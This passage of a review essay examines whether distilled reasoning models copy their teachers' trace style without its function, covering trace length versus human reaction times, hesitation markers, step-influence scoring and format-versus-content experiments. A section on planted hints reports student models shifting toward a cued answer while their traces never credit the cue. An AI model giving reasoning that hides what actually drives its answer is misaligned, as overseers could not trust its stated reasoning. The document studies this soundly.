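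For those teachers, Hu and colleagues' premise is too strong, because a long trace may contain steps that never helped the teacher reach its answer. This weakens their contrast between a teacher whose steps serve a purpose and a student that copies only the form. It also makes the puzzle-box comparison more apt, since the demonstrator didn't need to move the bolt either.

### Trace length and human reaction times

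Hu and colleagues tested whether students learn when to think hard by comparing the length of models' traces with the time people need for the same problems. De Varda and colleagues had reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 writes more tokens on problems that take people longer. The match also held between types of problem. According to MIT News, arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while puzzles made of coloured grids took the most of both.

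Hu and colleagues reused the human data for arithmetic in digits and in words, syllogisms, judgements of whether statements are consistent, relational reasoning (such as working out an order from pairwise comparisons) and intuitive judgements about causes. They left out the grid puzzles, which they considered visual. They tested 14 models on the problems: DeepSeek-R1, its six students, DeepSeek-V3, which does not write a separate trace, and six instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models for comparison. For each model, they correlated the logarithm of its token count with human reaction times within each task, then averaged the correlations across tasks. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.

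| | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Six students | Six comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human times | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy, all tasks | 97.2% | 95.9% | 90.0% | 85.7% |
| Accuracy, syllogisms | 100% | 100% | 96.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy, relational reasoning | 94.2% | 94.2% | 87.2% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy, intuitive judgements | 88.9% | 81.2% | 67.1% | 64.8% |

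The students wrote about as much as the teacher on average, but they distributed the text differently across problems. Their lengths matched human times less well than the comparison models' lengths did, a difference expected by chance about once in a hundred times. Their lengths also seemed to match those of the teacher, R1, less well. Hu and colleagues found an average correlation with R1's lengths of 0.32 for the students and 0.39 for the comparison models, though this difference was only borderline significant.

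The paper's title pairs two Chinese idioms for the possible outcomes. In one, a person tries to imitate the way people walk in the city of Handan, fails, and forgets their own way of walking. The other describes a student who surpasses the teacher as a dye that is bluer than the indigo plant it comes from. Hu and colleagues conclude that the first idiom fits.

They also propose a mechanism. They measured each model's inefficiency as its average token count divided by its accuracy. When they plotted each student's inefficiency against its comparison model's and fitted a line through the origin, the slope was about 2.44. They concluded that students inflate the length of their output by a fixed factor, whatever the difficulty of the problem.

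### What the comparison can and can't show

A line fitted to averages can't show whether a student multiplies the comparison model's length by the same factor on every problem. Suppose the comparison model writes 100 tokens on an easy problem and 300 on a hard one, an average of 200. A student with the same accuracy and an average of 488 tokens has a multiplier of 2.44. It could have written 244 and 732 tokens, which is 2.44 times the comparison model's length on each problem. But it could also have written 488 tokens on both, regardless of difficulty, or 100 and 876, increasing its length more sharply with difficulty than the comparison model does.

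Hu and colleagues' correlations in fact rule out a fixed factor. If every student trace were 2.44 times as long as the comparison model's trace on the same problem, then

log C_student = log C_comparison + log 2.44

where C is the token count. Adding a constant to every value leaves a correlation unchanged, so the students would have matched human times exactly as well as the comparison models, at 0.53. They reached only 0.34, so the factor must have varied from problem to problem, in ways that had little to do with how long people took.

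Some of that variation may come from how the models generated text. Hu and colleagues had them always choose the most probable next token, so each model gave one answer per problem. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) reports that this setting makes reasoning models more likely to get stuck repeating themselves. When Arthur used random sampling and averaged 25 runs, the correlation with human times rose from 0.41 to 0.55 for one model and from 0.23 to 0.32 for another. A student that loops on a few easy problems would have a lower correlation even if it usually scaled its effort sensibly. Averaging several sampled runs of each student would show how much of the fall remains.

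The choice of comparison models is a more serious problem. Hu and colleagues describe them as the students' pre-distillation baselines, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that five of the six students began as base models. The comparison models for those five are other models trained from the same bases, not earlier versions of the students. The lower correlation therefore shows that one kind of further training produced a better match than another, not that distillation destroyed a match the students once had. Hu and colleagues also counted only the trace for the students but the whole response for the comparison models.

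The same problem affects the best evidence on the other side, the students' higher accuracy. All six students beat their comparison models, with the largest gains on syllogisms and relational reasoning, which require several inferences. On syllogisms, the smallest student scored 81 percent and its comparison model 50 percent. In arithmetic, the comparison models already answered 97 to 98 percent correctly, so extra text could hardly help. This pattern would be expected if the longer traces helped, but differences between instruction training and distillation could also explain it. Only the largest student, with 70 billion parameters, is compared with the checkpoint it was trained from. Its average accuracy rose from 95.3 to 96.4 percent, a gain of just six problems.

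### Is human reaction time the right yardstick?

Arthur gave 120 people and eight models short stories with a missing middle and asked which of two explanations fitted better. DeepSeek-V3 and the comparison models matched human reaction times nearly as well as R1, without R1's long reasoning traces. R1's correlation with human times was 0.33 and V3's was 0.20, a difference that could be due to chance with only 160 problems. These results give little support to Hu and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning leads models to distribute effort much as humans do. Even with ideal baselines, reaction times would measure the function of reasoning only indirectly.

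A model can also write more on hard problems without benefiting from the extra text. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed the data from de Varda's study for six reasoning models, including R1, and compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On the grid puzzles and the intuitive judgements, people's successful attempts tended to take longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. On relational reasoning, the result for the models depended on whether Wang analysed them separately or together with the people, and each model made only five to eight errors. Failed traces on the grid puzzles also contained more expressions such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful traces of the same length. Each model attempted each problem only once, so the comparison is between different models and cannot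 show whether any one model wastes its longer attempts.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, varied the length of reasoning traces from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and also removed the traces. Accuracy hardly changed in five of six tasks. They suggest that reasoning models write more on harder problems because their training data paired harder problems with longer demonstrations. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, reply that length follows difficulty too closely to be mere verbosity. For example, two gpt-oss models wrote more when adding three numbers than when adding two, and the harder version produced more text in 47 of 48 such comparisons. Hu and Wang also found that the model's effort setting barely changes trace length in arithmetic. Vankov and colleagues may therefore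 have found little effect partly because their manipulation changed trace length too little, but this does not explain why removing the trace also had little effect.

If Vankov and colleagues are right, a model can learn the link between length and difficulty by imitation. R1's students trained on hundreds of thousands of its traces, and a student that fitted them perfectly would write more wherever R1 does. The low correlation would then be a sign of incomplete copying, at least on problems unlike those in the training set. Children who overimitate copy a demonstration too faithfully, whereas the student models in Hu and colleagues' study seem to have learned to write at length without learning where R1 writes more.

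### Very small students that learn to hesitate

In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence of copying. They trained their students from known instruction-tuned checkpoints and also tested those checkpoints without further training. They counted reflective markers, which are words and phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" that signal hesitation or checking.

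To vary how much the teacher hesitates, they blended two models from the same family, a reasoning model and one that answers briefly. If θ_R and θ_I are the parameters of the two models, the blended teacher has the parameters

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_R + λθ_I

At λ = 0 the teacher is the reasoning model, and at λ = 1 it is the brief one. Kim and colleagues used three such pairs of models, with six values of λ for each pair. Each teacher taught three students with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, for a total of 54 combinations. They took the training problems from a standard collection of competition mathematics and kept only those that every version of a teacher had solved. The brief model had therefore solved all of them, so most of the extra steps in the long solutions were unnecessary.

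On new problems, the students' use of markers closely followed the teacher's. For each pair of student and teacher family, the correlation across the six values of λ was between 0.82 and 1.00. The students wrote 0.4 markers per thousand words before training and 22 after training on the pure reasoning models' solutions, more than the 13 to 16 in those solutions. Much of the surplus probably comes from students that got stuck in loops, since the rate in the first 300 words was about 12.5. Even so, the students showed no sign of the selectivity seen in children in Evans and colleagues' experiment.

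In 41 of the 54 combinations, the student was less accurate than it had been before training. The averages over the nine pairings of students and teacher families show the pattern:

| Student | Markers per 1,000 words | Tokens per response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.4 | 813 | 26.9% |
| Trained on the reasoning model | 22.0 | 4,820 | 13.9% |
| The same, with shared directions removed | 0.6 | 1,075 | 24.7% |
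| The same, cut off at a similar length | 15.0 | 1,076 | 16.0% |
| Trained on the brief model | 1.6 | 1,218 | 24.3% |

The third row comes from an edit to the students' parameters. Kim and colleagues trained the students with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters fixed and stores the change to each layer in two small matrices. In this study, each change consisted of 16 directions, or independent patterns of adjustment. Students of teachers that still reasoned at length had five to eight of these directions largely in common. To remove them, Kim and colleagues replaced the change ΔW in each layer with

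ΔW′ = (I − VVᵀ)ΔW

where I is the identity matrix and the columns of V are the shared directions. The edit subtracts the part of the change that lies along those directions and keeps the rest.

Most of the hesitation disappeared, and accuracy rose by nearly 11 points. Cutting the unedited student's traces to a similar length and asking for an answer recovered only about 2 points, so shorter responses alone do not explain the gain. One problem was to count the whole numbers that divide 196. The student trained on the reasoning model began with "Alright" and "Hmm", tried one division after another, and was still repeating itself when it reached the limit of 7,680 tokens. With the shared directions removed, it factored the number and gave the right answer in 458 tokens. This example illustrates the effect but not how common it is, because the paper's rule for selecting examples picked a problem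 on which the edit had helped.

Kim and colleagues also added the shared directions, at double strength, to students of the brief models. These students began to hesitate as well, but the share of responses they finished fell from at least 78 percent to about 5 percent. This looks like the form of long reasoning without its function, but the doubled strength makes the case artificial.

The removal results also have a simpler explanation, which is that the edit may have undone most of the students' training rather than one habit. The shared directions accounted for about half or more of the size of the change that training made to the students. With two of the three teacher families, removing these directions returned the students to roughly their accuracy before training. With one family, removing random directions of the same total size suppressed the markers almost as well. Removing the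 shared directions had a clearly larger effect than removing the strongest directions in the students' training in only four of the nine pairings.

Many responses scored zero because the student never finished, so the fall in accuracy does not by itself show that hesitation makes models worse. Among finished responses, students of the reasoning models did better than students of the brief models in eight of nine pairings, though they may have finished mainly the easier problems. The teacher's markers, format and length also mostly changed together, so the experiment does not isolate the step effect of a single "wait".

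The small scale of the experiments also limits the result. The students had at most a billion parameters and trained on about 1,000 to 2,300 problems, while even DeepSeek's smallest student was larger and had hundreds of times as many examples. Kim and colleagues suggest that their students may not have recovered from a known drop in accuracy, which a small amount of long reasoning data causes and more data fully reverses only in larger models. They also did not test whether the shared directions appear when training changes all of a model's parameters. Their results show that very small students can copy hesitation that doesn't help them, but don't establish this for the students people commonly use.

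### Borrowing another model's style

Training on text other than reasoning traces can also do this kind of damage. In 2026, researchers fine-tuned several capable models on other models' answers to everyday chat requests. The trained models kept most of their ability to follow instructions and answer multiple-choice questions, but some did much worse on mathematics that requires long reasoning. This happened even when a stronger model had written the answers, so imitating a weak teacher can't be the whole explanation.

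The researchers tentatively concluded that training had pushed the models into a style of reasoning they were bad at using. The damage was shallow enough that a few chat answers a model had written before the training usually restored most of its performance, even though they were unrelated to the test problems. Beginning the model's response with a few words in its old style also helped. When the researchers attached one label to the foreign answers and another to a second set of training data, the model did worse only under the first label. The children in Nielsen and Blank's experiment similarly adapted to whichever adult stayed, but a model can adapt to a label without a social motive, because the training loss depends on everything in the prompt, including the label.

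These experiments support the claim that a model can copy another model's style of reasoning without gaining its skill. They also suggest that the model's original skill survives beneath the copied style. However, these models already had a practised reasoning style of their own. Most of DeepSeek's students did not, so they may have gained more from R1's style.

An unfamiliar style could also explain why Kim and colleagues' students often got worse even with the brief teachers, whose reasoning contained hardly any hesitation for them to copy. Accuracy fell below the untrained level in six of the nine pairings with brief teachers. The Qwen student lost less than 1 point with a brief Qwen teacher of the same generation but 10 points with a brief Llama teacher. The Llama student doesn't fit this explanation because it improved by 6 to 7 points with either teacher.

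## The view that students depend on the steps they copy

A student may instead need the steps it copies, including some that its teacher could have skipped, like the written product in the pencil problem. A small model trained on a large model's traces may have to write out the steps to reach an answer that the large model may have computed before writing anything.

### Answering with and without a trace

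In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on five collections of multiple-choice questions. Three of the models were DeepSeek's students (Qwen with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama with 8 billion). Three were instruction-tuned models from the same families. The other two, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, are reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. The questions covered common sense (CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA), puzzles told as stories (MuSR), the American law-school admission test (LSAT) and graduate-level science (GPQA). The team mainly chose collections where earlier research had found that written reasoning helped little.

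They split each trace into steps r₁, r₂, …, r_N at the blank lines. After each step they interrupted the model, told it to answer from its reasoning so far, and recorded

cᵢ = p(final answer | question, r₁, …, rᵢ)

where the final answer is the one the model gave after its whole trace, and p is its probability among the available options. The first value, c₀, is the model's confidence before any reasoning. If the trace only justifies a choice the model has already made, c starts high and stays there.

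In the distilled models, the answer after the trace differed from the answer before it in 65 percent of cases. The figure was 25 percent for the instruction-tuned models and 24 percent for the reasoning models. Accuracy shows a similar contrast. Averaged over the nine test sets that make up the five collections, the trace added about 30 percentage points for the distilled models, 14 for the reasoning models and less than 1 for the instruction-tuned models. Three models built on the same Qwen base show how uneven the gains were (accuracy in percent, without and then with a trace):

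| Model | CommonsenseQA | LSAT reading | LSAT logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 87 → 86 | 87 → 82 | 34 → 36 |
| QwQ-32B | 84 → 87 | 85 → 90 | 40 → 93 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 19 → 86 | 86 → 86 | 37 → 80 |

Without a trace, the distilled model did no better on CommonsenseQA than guessing among five options. It very likely has the knowledge, since an instruction-tuned model from the same base scored 87 percent. It can also answer some questions without a trace, since it did very well that way on the reading passages. It may have had little practice at answering commonsense questions directly, because DeepSeek's reasoning examples put a trace before the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that the students learned general procedures from R1's traces, and that they were pushed less toward writing reasoning people like because they had no training on human preferences.

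The 65 percent figure is therefore easy to misread as a rate of changing one's mind. If a model's first answer has nothing to do with its final one, the two will differ 80 percent of the time on questions with five options and 50 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, so near-random first answers would produce an average of roughly 65 percent. The distilled models did favour some options over others, however. Their initial uncertainty on CommonsenseQA averaged 0.59, on a scale where 0 is certainty and 1 is an even spread over the options. Since the first answers of all three models were right only about a fifth of the time, the models must have favoured those options for reasons unrelated to which was correct.

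These results show that the students need to write something before they answer many of these questions. The team did not test the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, so the results don't show whether it could have skipped that writing. The two reasoning models are only stand-ins for it, and on the logic puzzles they also gained more than 50 points from their traces.

### Why the late jump proves little

In the distilled models, confidence in the final answer often rose sharply near the end of the trace, frequently at the very last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the model needed the entire trace. But the changes at each step always add up to the total:

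(c₁ − c₀) + (c₂ − c₁) + … + (c_N − c_{N−1}) = c_N − c₀

The method credits each step with the rise that immediately follows it. Suppose a model weighs five options and then writes that the second is best. Most of the rise will come at that last sentence, even though the model weighed the options earlier. The flat stretch before it may include both steps that made the conclusion possible and steps that contributed nothing, and we cannot tell them apart from the curve.

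*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method and found that several families of reasoning models typically settle on an answer well before the trace ends, often in a single step. Later steps left the answer's probability unchanged, and stopping before them shortened traces by up to 55 percent with negligible loss of accuracy. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both may be right about their own cases, but a late jump is evidently not a general feature of written reasoning.

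### Traces that steer the answer without giving the reason

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also planted cues in the questions. One was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and the other was a block of hidden-looking data with an answer field. When a model switched to the cued option, they had GPT-4.1 judge whether the trace credited the cue for the answer rather than merely mentioning it.

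After a correction for chance switches, the 7-billion-parameter student's traces credited the professor in 42 percent of such cases on CommonsenseQA and 46 percent on GPQA, but credited the answer field in 2 percent and 0 percent, respectively. Yet in the two smaller students, confidence in the cued option often rose during traces that never acknowledged the cue. In the reasoning models, confidence in that option was usually high from the start, even when the trace credited the cue. A trace's faithfulness about a cue is therefore not a reliable sign of how much the trace influences the answer.

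The cue stayed in the prompt, so the rise in the students' confidence might have come from the cue rather than the text of the trace. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, separated the two in another of DeepSeek's students, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They found 40 exam questions on which a professor's hint raised the rate of a particular wrong answer by at least 10 points. For each question, they chose one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the trace off after each sentence in turn, placed each opening under the same question without the hint, and had the model finish it 100 times.

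The more of the trace the team carried over, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual and didn't come from any single sentence. The team had picked traces that ended in the hinted answer, so the opening of a trace probably already favored it, and the experiment doesn't show how common such traces are. It does show that the text the student has written affects its answer. The student also wrote "wait" 30 percent less often when it had a hint, so its use of the word was not a fixed habit.

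### Scoring single sentences

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, estimated the influence of individual sentences in the same 14-billion-parameter student. They took ten competition problems that it solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence s, they resampled the rest of the trace much as for the step effect, with 100 continuations each way, but compared all the answers and not just the share that was correct:

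I(s) = Σₐ q(a) log[q(a) / p(a)]

where p(a) is the share of continuations with the sentence that end in answer a, and q(a) is the share without it. I is zero if the sentence leaves the distribution of answers unchanged.

Sentences that planned, or that expressed doubt and backtracked, influenced the answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. Sentences that checked earlier work had less influence. Similarly, in DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama student, planning and doubt had more influence than calculation. This counts against the idea that students' hesitation is always empty, at least for students much larger than those Kim and colleagues trained. However, I(s) also rises when a sentence misleads the model, so a high value doesn't mean that the sentence helps.

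In one problem, the student must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. At its thirteenth sentence, the student decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that reached the right answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing an answer at that point would have missed the change, because the student had not yet done the conversion and would still have answered wrongly. When Bogdan and colleagues scored all the sentences by forcing answers, calculations, rather than plans, scored highest.

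This matters for the most striking figures on idle steps. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, call a step "decorative" if it has almost no effect on the model's forced answer. They shift the numbers in the step by 1 to 3 and measure the change in the model's confidence in its original answer. They do this once with the earlier steps intact (D₁) and once with the numbers in those steps altered too (D₂). The score is

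½(|D₁| + |D₂|)

and a step counts as decorative at 0.005 or below. On a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60 percent of the steps written by the Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters were decorative. The figure was about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. For DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, the team reports a different cut-off on harder problems: only 6.4 percent of steps scored above 0.3. The figures therefore can't show whether students write more idle steps than their teachers.

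Larger models tended to have fewer decorative steps. If large models wrote many steps that only small ones need, they should have more. However, the comparison mixes model families and training methods, and none of the pairs is known to be a teacher and its student.

Some decorative steps were checks. In one trace, a model calculates the side of an octagon as 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14, then writes "Wait" and recalculates it to more decimal places, with the same result. More troublingly, after the team altered figures earlier in a trace, a model sometimes gave a wrong answer based on them even though the trace contained a correct check. Adjusting the model's internal activity during the check corrected at most about half of these errors. In the corrected cases, the model could evidently use the check but normally did not, which is closer to copying the form of checking than the octagon example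 is.

The shares of decorative steps probably overstate how much of a trace is useless. Forcing an answer understates the importance of a decision like the one in the thirteenth sentence. A model that detects an altered number and doesn't use it will also appear not to need the step. But the score does help identify which steps matter. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces, the model kept most of its accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it.

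### Do teacher and student attend to the same sentences?

When a language model computes the next token, components called attention heads assign weights to parts of the earlier text. Bogdan and colleagues found that some heads concentrate on a few sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) used such heads to compare a teacher with its student. The teacher was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, itself a student of R1, and the student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The team ran both models on 128 of the teacher's traces and ranked the sentences by the attention each model gave them.

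On competition mathematics, the correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 after. On general exam questions, it rose from 0.67 to 0.71. The two models also shared more of their top five sentences, rising from roughly 2.5 to 2.9 in mathematics and from 1.9 to 2.4 on the exam questions. Most of the agreement therefore existed before the student saw any of the teacher's traces, perhaps because any competent reader of a solution looks back at the same places.

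Attention is also weak evidence of dependence. In Bogdan and colleagues' study, the attention a sentence received had a correlation of only 0.22 with its measured effect on later sentences. The small rise could mean that the student learns to use the teacher's key steps, but it could also come from greater familiarity with the teacher's style.

### Does distillation tie answers more closely to reasoning?

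In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) concluded that distillation does not make a model's answers depend properly on its written reasoning. They ran two tests using six tasks in arithmetic, competition mathematics and logic. In one, they replaced the model's written reasoning with random reasoning. In the other, they added a remark to the question such as "I think the answer is w", where w was wrong. They regard a model as ideal if the first change significantly affects its accuracy and the second does not.

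DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student and the instruction-tuned Qwen model from the same base each showed the ideal pattern on three tasks, although the student's average accuracy was higher (84 against 76 percent). QwQ-32B, trained mainly by reinforcement learning, showed it on five tasks. The team infers that distillation improves performance without improving the causal link between reasoning and answer.

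Their detailed results are less damaging to the students than this suggests, because a tally of ideal tasks can make nearly equal results look fundamentally different. For the three students they tested, replacing the reasoning significantly changed accuracy in 17 of 18 combinations of student and task. Students usually missed the ideal pattern because the wrong suggestion affected their accuracy. This effect was small in the largest student, which lost 2.5 percent of its accuracy on average, compared with 5.3 percent for the instruction-tuned model. That student lost 2.2 percent of its accuracy in addition and 2.3 percent in multiplication, but only the second loss was statistically significant, so only multiplication counted as a failure.

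Fu and colleagues came close to testing whether students need steps that their teacher can skip. Reasoning models write a long trace and then usually a short worked solution. When the team randomised DeepSeek-R1's trace but kept its solution, R1 lost less than 2 percent of its accuracy on every task. In the two Qwen students, the trace had a significant effect on most tasks even when the solution was kept. The students seem to rely more directly than R1 on the trace when they answer. But R1 may have needed its trace to write the solution, and the team tested a later version of R1 than the one that taught the students.

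Another experiment gives a clearer reason for concern. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same problems by distillation and, separately, by reinforcement learning. The distilled version did better on ordinary competition problems but worse when the team inserted irrelevant facts, such as "given that a = 7 and b = −5" in a question that uses neither letter.

Reinforcement learning does not reliably make the answer depend more on the reasoning either. When Fu and colleagues applied it to an instruction-tuned model, the number of ideal tasks rose from one to four because the model resisted the wrong suggestions better, but the average effect of replacing the reasoning fell slightly, from 61 to 59 percent. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured dependence by cutting traces short during reinforcement learning. Dependence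 increased reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

### Misleading and helpful text

Depending on a trace is a weakness when the trace is wrong. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2026) took problems that a model could solve, cut off its trace, and inserted the beginning of a trace it had written for a different problem. They counted the model as recovering if it still answered the original question correctly. On mathematics problems that all 15 models had solved in every attempt, the average recovery rate was 75 percent. Four of DeepSeek's students recovered between 61 and 81 percent of the time. AM-Thinking-32B, which had the best ordinary score, recovered only 33 percent of the time, while the small Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98 percent of the time.

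The interruption did the most harm at the start of the trace, where models usually restate the question. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the original trace, recovery rose above 83 percent for all but two models. Restating the question adds no information, since it is already in the prompt, but it helped the models recover. An unneeded step can therefore be useful after an interruption, though the same step might well do nothing in an undisturbed trace.

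Students also pick up their teacher's tendency to lose track of its reasoning. Li and Goyal trained Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on correct traces from AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The three groups had similar benchmark scores, but the students taught by AM-Thinking-32B recovered significantly less often. Further reinforcement learning raised their recovery rate by 15 to 29 points and eliminated the difference. Filtering for correct answers did not prevent the weakness, presumably because it came from how the teacher wrote rather than from its mistakes.

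A model can have a useful step in its trace without being able to build on it. Li and Goyal gave ten models the opening of a stronger model's trace for mathematics problems they had solved at most once in eight attempts. The openings helped much less than one might expect. On the problems common to all ten, no model succeeded more than 9.2 percent of the time. Openings from a model's own teacher helped no more than those from other strong models. Even when an opening contained the right answer, the models sometimes rejected it and tried a different approach. The problems were very hard for these models, so the results are only weak evidence about how models use steps within their reach.

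### From the whole trace to a single step

A student can depend heavily on its trace even if each step has zero effect, because other steps can replace whichever one is missing. Conversely, a student might be right 80 percent of the time with or without a trace, even though particular sentences in its traces have large effects by leading it toward right or wrong answers. Resampling compares one trace with others the student might have written, not with having no trace.

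The 67-point gain on CommonsenseQA by the largest student in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' study is therefore strong evidence that the student's reasoning contributes to its answers, but it doesn't show which steps helped. A student can need a trace without needing every rechecked sum in it. To show that the student depends on such checks in a way the teacher doesn't, a researcher would have to remove them from both models' traces on the same problems and find that only the student gets worse. None of these experiments made that comparison.

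## The view that copied steps help without meaning what they say

A copied step might also help a student for reasons unrelated to its content. Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, reproduce a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 works out how many blue golf balls a juggler has if half of 16 balls are golf balls and half of the golf balls are blue. It finds the answer, 4, within a few lines, and the argument is complete at that point. It then visualizes the balls, solves the problem again with fractions and with equations, and checks the wording for a trick. A student that learns to write such repetitions might still answer more questions correctly, because they give it more room to compute or because the habit helps on harder problems.

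### Format, length and closeness

Three mechanisms could produce such a benefit. The first is format, which consists of a trace's stages, their order and the reflective markers between them. A student might do better because it has learned to restate a problem, try an approach, check it and try another, even if the numbers in its training traces were wrong.

Length could matter because a longer trace gives the model more room to compute before it answers, whatever the tokens are.

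Closeness is how natural the teacher's text is to the student, and it acts during training. Since unfamiliar text produces the largest corrections, much of the training may go into matching the teacher's style. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a study of models that operate websites, measures the distance as

G = ℓ(teacher's text) − ℓ(student's own text)

where ℓ is the student's average loss per token. In that study, the teacher's explanations of its actions were the part most foreign to the student.

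The mechanisms predict different results when researchers alter the training traces:

| Change to the traces | Format | Length | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers, same layout | Little loss | Little loss | Loss if the numbers surprise the student |
| Shorter, with every stage kept | Little loss | Loss | Little loss |
| Steps in random order | Loss | Little loss | Some loss |
| Reworded in the student's style | Little change | Little change | Gain |

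If the content does the work, wrong numbers should hurt and rewording should make little difference.

### Can a template replace a reasoning model?

Lippmann and Yang tested format by having a model without long reasoning imitate one that has it. They analysed 16,710 successful traces from R1 and described them as moving back and forth between four stages: framing the problem, exploring, verifying and drawing things together. They then gave GPT-4o a prompt that prescribed these stages and supplied reflective markers for moving between them. They kept 18,242 traces with correct answers, averaging 2,101 tokens, and the same number from R1, averaging 2,521. The table shows what percentage of 500 competition problems three instruction-tuned students solved after training on each set:

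| Training data | Llama, 3B | Ministral, 8B | Qwen, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 52.8 | 76.8 |
| Answers without traces | 40.6 | 56.2 | 78.8 |
| R1's traces | 68.4 | 78.2 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o's template traces | 64.2 | 77.0 | 83.4 |
| Template traces, wrong final answers | 48.2 | 62.8 | 80.2 |

Training on the template traces worked nearly as well as training on R1's. On AIME 2024, the Qwen student trained on the template traces solved 14 of the 30 problems, while GPT-4o solved 5 with the same prompt. The student could hardly have learned that much from a weaker teacher, so the format probably brought out an ability it already had.

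The wrong-answer traces are weaker evidence than they seem. To make them, Lippmann and Yang replaced only the final answer, for example 9.9 with 9.11, and they acknowledge that the rest of the trace still contains correct reasoning. Yet a single wrong line at the end of about two thousand tokens lowered the two smaller students' scores by 14 to 16 points. Content evidently has a large effect on these students, although answers that contradict the reasoning may also teach a student to disregard its own trace. The experiment also did not include a student trained on GPT-4o's ordinary solutions to the same problems, which would have shown how much the template itself contributed.

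Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, altered the body of the traces as well. Their teacher was an early version of QwQ-32B and their student an instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size. They trained it on different versions of 4,618 correct traces and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Training traces | Average accuracy |
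|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Unchanged | 66.3% |
| Traces that end in wrong answers | 63.1% |
| All reflective markers removed | 63.0% |
| 70 percent of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| All digits randomised | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, worked solution kept | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

The small losses in this table may be mostly noise. Wrong answers lowered the score by 3.2 points, but 2.5 of those points come from three AIME problems. The student also scored higher with half of the markers removed (65.9 percent) than with a fifth removed (62.3 percent). The words "wait" and "alternatively" seem to contribute little by themselves.

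The results with random digits don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. When 70 percent of the digits are random, the correct digit still appears 37 percent of the time, because a random digit is occasionally right, while each wrong digit appears only 7 percent of the time. A student that favours the most frequent digit will therefore still learn to calculate correctly. When all the digits are random, every digit is equally frequent, so the traces no longer teach any arithmetic, and accuracy collapses. Fine-tuning can average out many unsystematic errors, but only if the correct digit is still the most frequent one.

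The shuffled traces are this experiment's best evidence that length and reflective markers alone don't explain the gains from training. The student trained on them wrote longer traces, with more markers, than the student trained on the originals. More than 92 percent of its responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. It had learned to imitate reflection, but its accuracy was no better than before training.

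However, what Li and colleagues call structure is partly content. A check works only if it comes after the result it checks and concerns the same problem, so shuffling or replacing steps destroys the procedure as well as the layout. This is also the best reply to the claim that students learn only style, because a student that copies "let me check" together with the recalculation that follows may learn to recalculate. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) supports this reply. The researchers first trained models on solutions that included backtracking and checking, then applied reinforcement learning. Models first trained on incorrect solutions eventually did as well as those trained on correct ones, as long as the solutions showed these behaviours.

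### Traces about the wrong problem

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a search algorithm that always picks the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. Each line of a trace records a cell that the algorithm has explored or added to its list of cells to explore, along with both distances, so a program can check whether the trace is valid.

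Some models trained on paths alone, some on correct traces and paths, and some on swapped traces, which belonged to a different maze from the one in the problem. The paths were always correct. The team later repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model. In this table, "familiar" mazes are of the kind used in training, and "corridor" mazes have long passages and few branches:

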